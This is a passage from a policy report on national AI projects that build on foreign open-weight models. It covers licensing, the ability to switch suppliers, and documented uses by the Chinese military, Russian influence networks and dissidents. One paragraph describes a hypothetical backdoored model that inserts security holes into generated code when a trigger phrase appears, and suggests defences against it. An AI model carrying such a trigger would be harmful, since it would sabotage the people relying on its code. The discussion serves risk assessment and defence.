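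Of the 40 projects, 23 (58 per cent) relied at least partly on someone else's base model. The share of all 50 could be from 46 to 66 per cent, depending on what the other ten did. Some projects used several base models, so there were 36 uses in total.

| Base model | Developer | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta, United States | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral, France | 7 |
| Gemma | Google, United States | 6 |
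| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 5 |
| Whisper (speech recognition) | OpenAI, United States | 3 |
| Other | | 1 |

American companies supplied nearly two-thirds of the base models, although Chinese models dominate many other measures of open-model use. Qwen gained one new project in each quarter of 2025: two in Thailand, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Uganda. Consensus Drift calculates that at this pace, Chinese models could account for about a quarter of new national projects by the end of 2027, but four projects are very few to extrapolate from.

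Llama and Qwen account for 19 of the 36 uses, and it's uncertain whether either will stay open. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company's Muse Spark model wasn't suitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach.

The index counts Singapore's SEA-LION among the Qwen projects, but such counts can date quickly. AI Singapore has since moved to Nvidia's Nemotron 3, replacing a Chinese supplier with an American one. Nvidia looks a little steadier than it did in mid-November, since Jensen Huang's resignation was short-lived, according to The Business Times.

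### Licences and hidden behaviour

A ministry can read a licence before it builds anything, so this risk is fairly easy to manage. K3's licence, for example, covers our tax ministry's internal use, but a state-owned company that sold access to the model might need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

These conditions also affect people who use a national model. Consensus Drift finds that governments generally publish an adapted model under the base model's licence. Of the 50 projects, 26 use permissive licences and 11 add restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use.

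Hidden behaviour is harder to deal with. The censorship in Chinese models shows that a developer's choices remain in a model after it is downloaded. A deliberate trap could be much less visible, such as a model that adds a security hole to the code it writes only when a request contains a certain phrase. The ministry could reduce the danger by keeping the server off the internet and having a second model check the code, though that check would be less reliable if one of the models had been trained on the other's answers.

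A foreign closed model could contain the same trap, so the risk isn't a reason to prefer one. Its developer could also add a trap after the customer had finished testing, whereas a downloaded model stays the same until the ministry installs an update. For the most sensitive work, such as military planning, a government might reasonably avoid both.

### Self-sufficiency, switching and mutual dependence

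People who demand digital sovereignty may want their country to make everything itself, to be able to change suppliers, or to have something its suppliers need. The events of 2026 are evidence about all three.

**Self-sufficiency** would have protected a country from both governments, but even China doesn't have it. A source told Reuters that the computing power available in China couldn't replace what Moonshot rents abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the American restrictions to widen the gap in the near term but make Chinese AI less vulnerable over time. China can wait because it has its own chip industry, which very few of the countries that use its models have.

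A domestic model can also break down. Thoughtworks notes that the EU's proposed sovereignty levels specify who controls a cloud service but not what happens when it fails. It adds that owning a model doesn't automatically make a government accountable to the people whose benefits the model assesses, and that those people may have no way to challenge its answers.

**The ability to switch** base models is much cheaper. AI Singapore's final training of its larger Nemotron-based model took about 6,750 chip-hours, which would cost $27,000 even at $4 an hour. Salaries, data and testing cost far more, but most of that work can be reused with the next base model.

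Companies can also spread their work over several models from the start. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, sells Fugu, which sends each task to the most suitable models in a pool and lets customers exclude some models. But if every model in the pool were closed and American, a broader version of the June order could stop them all.

The suppliers therefore have to be independent of each other. If, to use invented odds, each of two suppliers had a one-in-ten chance of stopping in a given year, and the risks were unrelated, a customer would lose both about once in a hundred years. If one government could stop both, that would happen closer to once in ten years. American and Chinese open models make a better pair than two from the same country, but they aren't fully independent, since American chip rules affect both.

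**Mutual dependence** means that a supplier would hurt itself by cutting a customer off. It did little to help foreign customers in June. According to The Next Web, the bargain that brought Fable back was between Anthropic and the US government. Foreign users probably have somewhat more influence on China, because its companies have gained customers and a reputation abroad by releasing open models. That gives Beijing a reason to keep automatic licences easy to get, though people who download a model for free have little leverage over it.

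Moonshot's need for computing power could give some governments more bargaining power. The company has been trying to rent more capacity in Europe, and a European government could ask it to keep releasing its models openly in return. But if the data centre used enough American chips, the US government would have to approve the deal.

Most countries can't make their own chips and have little that the United States or China badly needs, so the ability to switch models is probably the best they can get. A ministry could test whether it has this ability before it needs it by running its ordinary work on a second model from another country for a week each year and seeing what fails.

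## Use of open models by authoritarian states and by dissidents

Authoritarian governments and some of the people they try to silence also want models that no foreign company can switch off. There is much more evidence about the governments, and most of it concerns China. Research papers show what scientists have tried, procurement records show what officials wanted to buy, and AI companies' reports on banned users show a little of what some officials do. There is less evidence of models in regular use.

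### Chinese military research on Llama

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a model meant to process intelligence and answer military questions. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, report that two of the three institutions behind it belong to the main research academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. The researchers started from a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. (Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2, but the release date they give is that of the first LLaMA.)

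ChatBIT's developers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogues. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that most models learn from. That comparison is unfair because fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training, and Vicuna's developers used only about 70,000 conversations. But she was right to doubt the results, because the researchers claimed that ChatBIT beat models about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4 without explaining how they measured performance. They also didn't say whether anyone was using it.

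Other papers described using Llama for electronic warfare and for processing police data. Meta's terms forbid military use, and the company called the PLA's use unauthorized but had few ways to stop it. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concludes that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" adapted models from Meta and BigScience, among others, for intelligence work. People with military ties have experimented with foreign weights, but the papers don't show that any soldier or police officer used the results.

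### What the Chinese army has asked for

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted systems to recognize people by their face or walk, recover deleted data and predict social unrest from news and social media. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, which suggests they were for experiments. Many did not involve language models.

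DeepSeek became popular with China's army in 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on its models. The army had already awarded some of the contracts, mostly to private companies. Reuters, in a review republished by TechCentral, found a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen. Reuters couldn't establish that all the products existed. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because Cheung gave Reuters his findings early.

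*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, gives more examples. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation and flight path analysis, and another request concerned propaganda and "psychological attack". A PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably the version of R1 that DeepSeek distilled into a Llama model, so the laboratory may have been asking for American weights without naming them. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that one can't tell from such documents how widely the army has adopted AI.

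Cheung and Lau cite Chinese specialists at an artillery academy who consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones and warn that V3, another DeepSeek model, sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

These records are also weak evidence about the effects of open release. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so China's army could probably get its models even if the weights were private. Publishing the weights mainly helps small contractors, who can build on a model without asking its developer.

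### Surveillance and harassment of critics

Chinese police have tested DeepSeek for analysing surveillance video, but Cheung and Lau say the police mostly use it to draft documents. VOA (2025) reported that three Chinese security companies had announced plans to build DeepSeek into their services. One of them, NetEase, said the model would improve censorship and surveillance. Such announcements don't show how well the products work or who uses them.

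OpenAI has seen more of these tools because some people who build or operate them also use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes banned accounts, probably from China, whose users were promoting a tool for monitoring social media. The users said the tool looked for calls to protest about human rights in China and that they sent its findings to Chinese embassies. One user asked ChatGPT to fix code that named Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the model behind the tool. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had used the tool.

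OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most detailed case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against dissidents, whose tactics included impersonating them online and spreading an obituary of one who was still alive. The user claimed that 300 people worked on such operations in one province and had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and an image-recognition model. OpenAI found online posts that matched several of the user's claims but couldn't confirm the ones about AI models.

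In October 2025, the same user asked ChatGPT to help with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The refusal hadn't stopped the operation. An open model, another closed model or a human writer could have done the work instead. Most of the posts OpenAI found had almost no viewers.

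OpenAI sells closed models, and these reports give it good publicity by showing that it can monitor and ban its users. They also cover only people who were careless enough to use ChatGPT for part of the work, so a police unit that used only local models would not appear in them.

### Russia's use of foreign weights

The best evidence of an open model in a working state-backed operation comes from Russia. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a network that set up at least 300 fake websites that year, many of them posing as local news outlets. It identifies two uncensored versions of Llama 3 8B that the network was likely running to write articles. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, reportedly helped pay for the network's machines.

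The network therefore doesn't depend on Western AI companies, which could ban it. But Llama may contribute little to its influence. The models seem to fill the websites with rewritten news, while people prepare the fake investigations and interviews that spread most widely.

Russian companies rely heavily on foreign weights too. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* reports that the newspaper Novaya Gazeta tested models from T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS and found they were based on Qwen. Yandex, Russia's largest search company, says it also started its Alice AI model from Qwen's weights, and that this made training about ten times faster than starting from random weights.

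The state-controlled bank Sber took a more independent route with GigaChat, although its developers admit that DeepSeek V3 "inspired" it. Novaya Gazeta found that GigaChat failed at fairly basic tasks, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, notes that its open-weight versions scored well below Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Yet Russia's AI Alliance, whose members include Yandex and T-Bank, describes their models in a statement as "a sovereign stack, independent of external suppliers".

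Customers of Yandex's business cloud also use foreign models directly. Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss together processed 42 per cent of the tokens there in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). This suggests that Russia would lose a lot without open weights, though commercial use isn't evidence of repression. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that these weights help Russia avoid Western clouds but make it more dependent on Beijing.

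### What open models offer dissidents

Government tenders and OpenAI's logs would rarely reveal a dissident's use of an open model, because exiled newspapers don't publish tenders and a model that runs offline leaves no trace in those logs. A human-rights investigator who described her tools in public might also help the police find her sources. The argument that open models help dissidents therefore rests on what the models can do rather than on documented use. The long list of documented state uses doesn't show that states use open models more than dissidents do.

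Suppose an investigator in exile receives 40 hours of recorded testimony and a thousand pages of leaked police files. She could transcribe the recordings on her own computer with Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-recognition model, so no outside company would hear them. She could also use a small language model to translate the files and search them for names. She would still have to check every passage she quoted, because small models make more mistakes than large ones.

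A critic inside China has another reason to use an open model, because a model running on her own laptop isn't subject to a server's filters. She would still have to avoid models with censorship in their weights. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of the country's binding AI rules. An authoritarian government may also count dissidents as criminals, and a Chinese government-backed framework described in the same paper warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

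A local model also keeps working when a government shuts down the internet. Someone who downloaded it beforehand and has electricity could use it to translate medical instructions or draft a legal complaint. But the model has no information about that day's events, and it can't send a video of a crackdown out of the country. Governments shut down the internet mainly to stop people from communicating, and a language model doesn't restore communication.

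The police can also seize the laptop and any documents and saved conversations on it. A closed service may leave fewer records on the laptop but more with the provider. For someone in China, records held by an American company could be safer than records at home, because the Chinese police can't simply seize them.

### Who would lose more without open weights?

How much open weights help authoritarian states and dissidents depends on what each could use instead. The table compares the likely effects if developers everywhere stopped publishing new models.

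| User | Likely alternative | What the user would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese security services | Models directly from Chinese developers | Little |
| Russian government and companies | Weaker domestic models, or private deals with Chinese developers | Time, quality and some independence from Beijing |
| Smaller authoritarian state | Systems from a foreign supplier | Independence, and perhaps some capability |
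| Exiled newspaper | Closed models | Confidentiality |
| Dissident inside the country | Older open models, censored services or blocked foreign ones | Access to better private models |

Dissidents would lose more relative to what they have. But states can apply even a small improvement on a much larger scale. If a better model made each of the 300 people in that Chinese province 10 per cent more productive, it would be like hiring 30 more. An exiled newsroom with six people would gain the equivalent of only six if the model doubled their output. (The productivity gains are invented.)

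Small models can also be more useful to the police than to investigators, because the police can tolerate more mistakes. At the electricity cost that one r/LocalLLaMA member calculated, a model could process 80 million social media posts of 100 tokens each for $20. If it wrongly flags someone, the police waste an hour interrogating them, and the innocent person suffers most of the harm. An investigator, however, may lose her credibility if she publishes one serious mistranslation.

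Withholding only the largest models wouldn't restrict authoritarian states while sparing dissidents, because both can use small ones. The code for the protest-monitoring tool specified a model with 8 billion parameters, and the Russian network apparently used models of the same size. Models this small can run on a dissident's own computer. Developers have already published them, so a new policy couldn't take them away from either side.

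### Country blocks and monitoring

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China or Russia. These blocks probably hurt dissidents more than officials. OpenAI describes another group, probably from China, that reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A dissident who does this may be in much more danger from the police than an officer who does it for work, and may also have no foreign bank card to pay with.

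But monitoring can help dissidents. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says that the company's models refused to write personal attacks on the exiled dissident Li Ying for a network that supported the Chinese government. Publishing such cases also shows people like Li how these campaigns work.

*Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, cites OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have disrupted some state-backed hackers if its models' weights had been public. NTIA responds that the hackers used closed models even though open ones were available. It considers the added military risk from open models unknown.

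Some users have since combined closed and open models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing tools that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI could see the preparation but not what happened afterwards. As open models improve, fewer such users will need ChatGPT, and OpenAI will have less to report about them.

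### Models trained in secret, and smaller states

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them for military dominance or severe repression. His warning about a model that a state trains in secret is part of this fear. In his reply for Anthropic, he says that whether the models are open is "irrelevant" to this threat.

He is probably right about China. According to a Pentagon report quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones in 2024, so the security services have less need for Llama than they once did. A lack of computing power may be a bigger obstacle for them than access to weights. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found that shortages of computing power and energy slowed the use of AI in many Chinese local governments. The procurement records contain no evidence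 of the secret model Amodei describes, though they cover unclassified requests, which would be unlikely to reveal one. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories build China's best models.

His argument works less well for smaller authoritarian states, which can't train models close to the frontier. Open weights give them abilities they couldn't develop themselves, although they could buy some of these abroad. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that Sberbank has offered to build "sovereign models" for friendly countries. A government that runs Qwen on its own machines doesn't need such a supplier and can ignore any conditions about human rights.

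If American and European developers stopped publishing weights but Chinese developers did not, an authoritarian government could still use Chinese models. If Chinese developers stopped too, the government would lose more, but its critics would also be limited to the models they already had.
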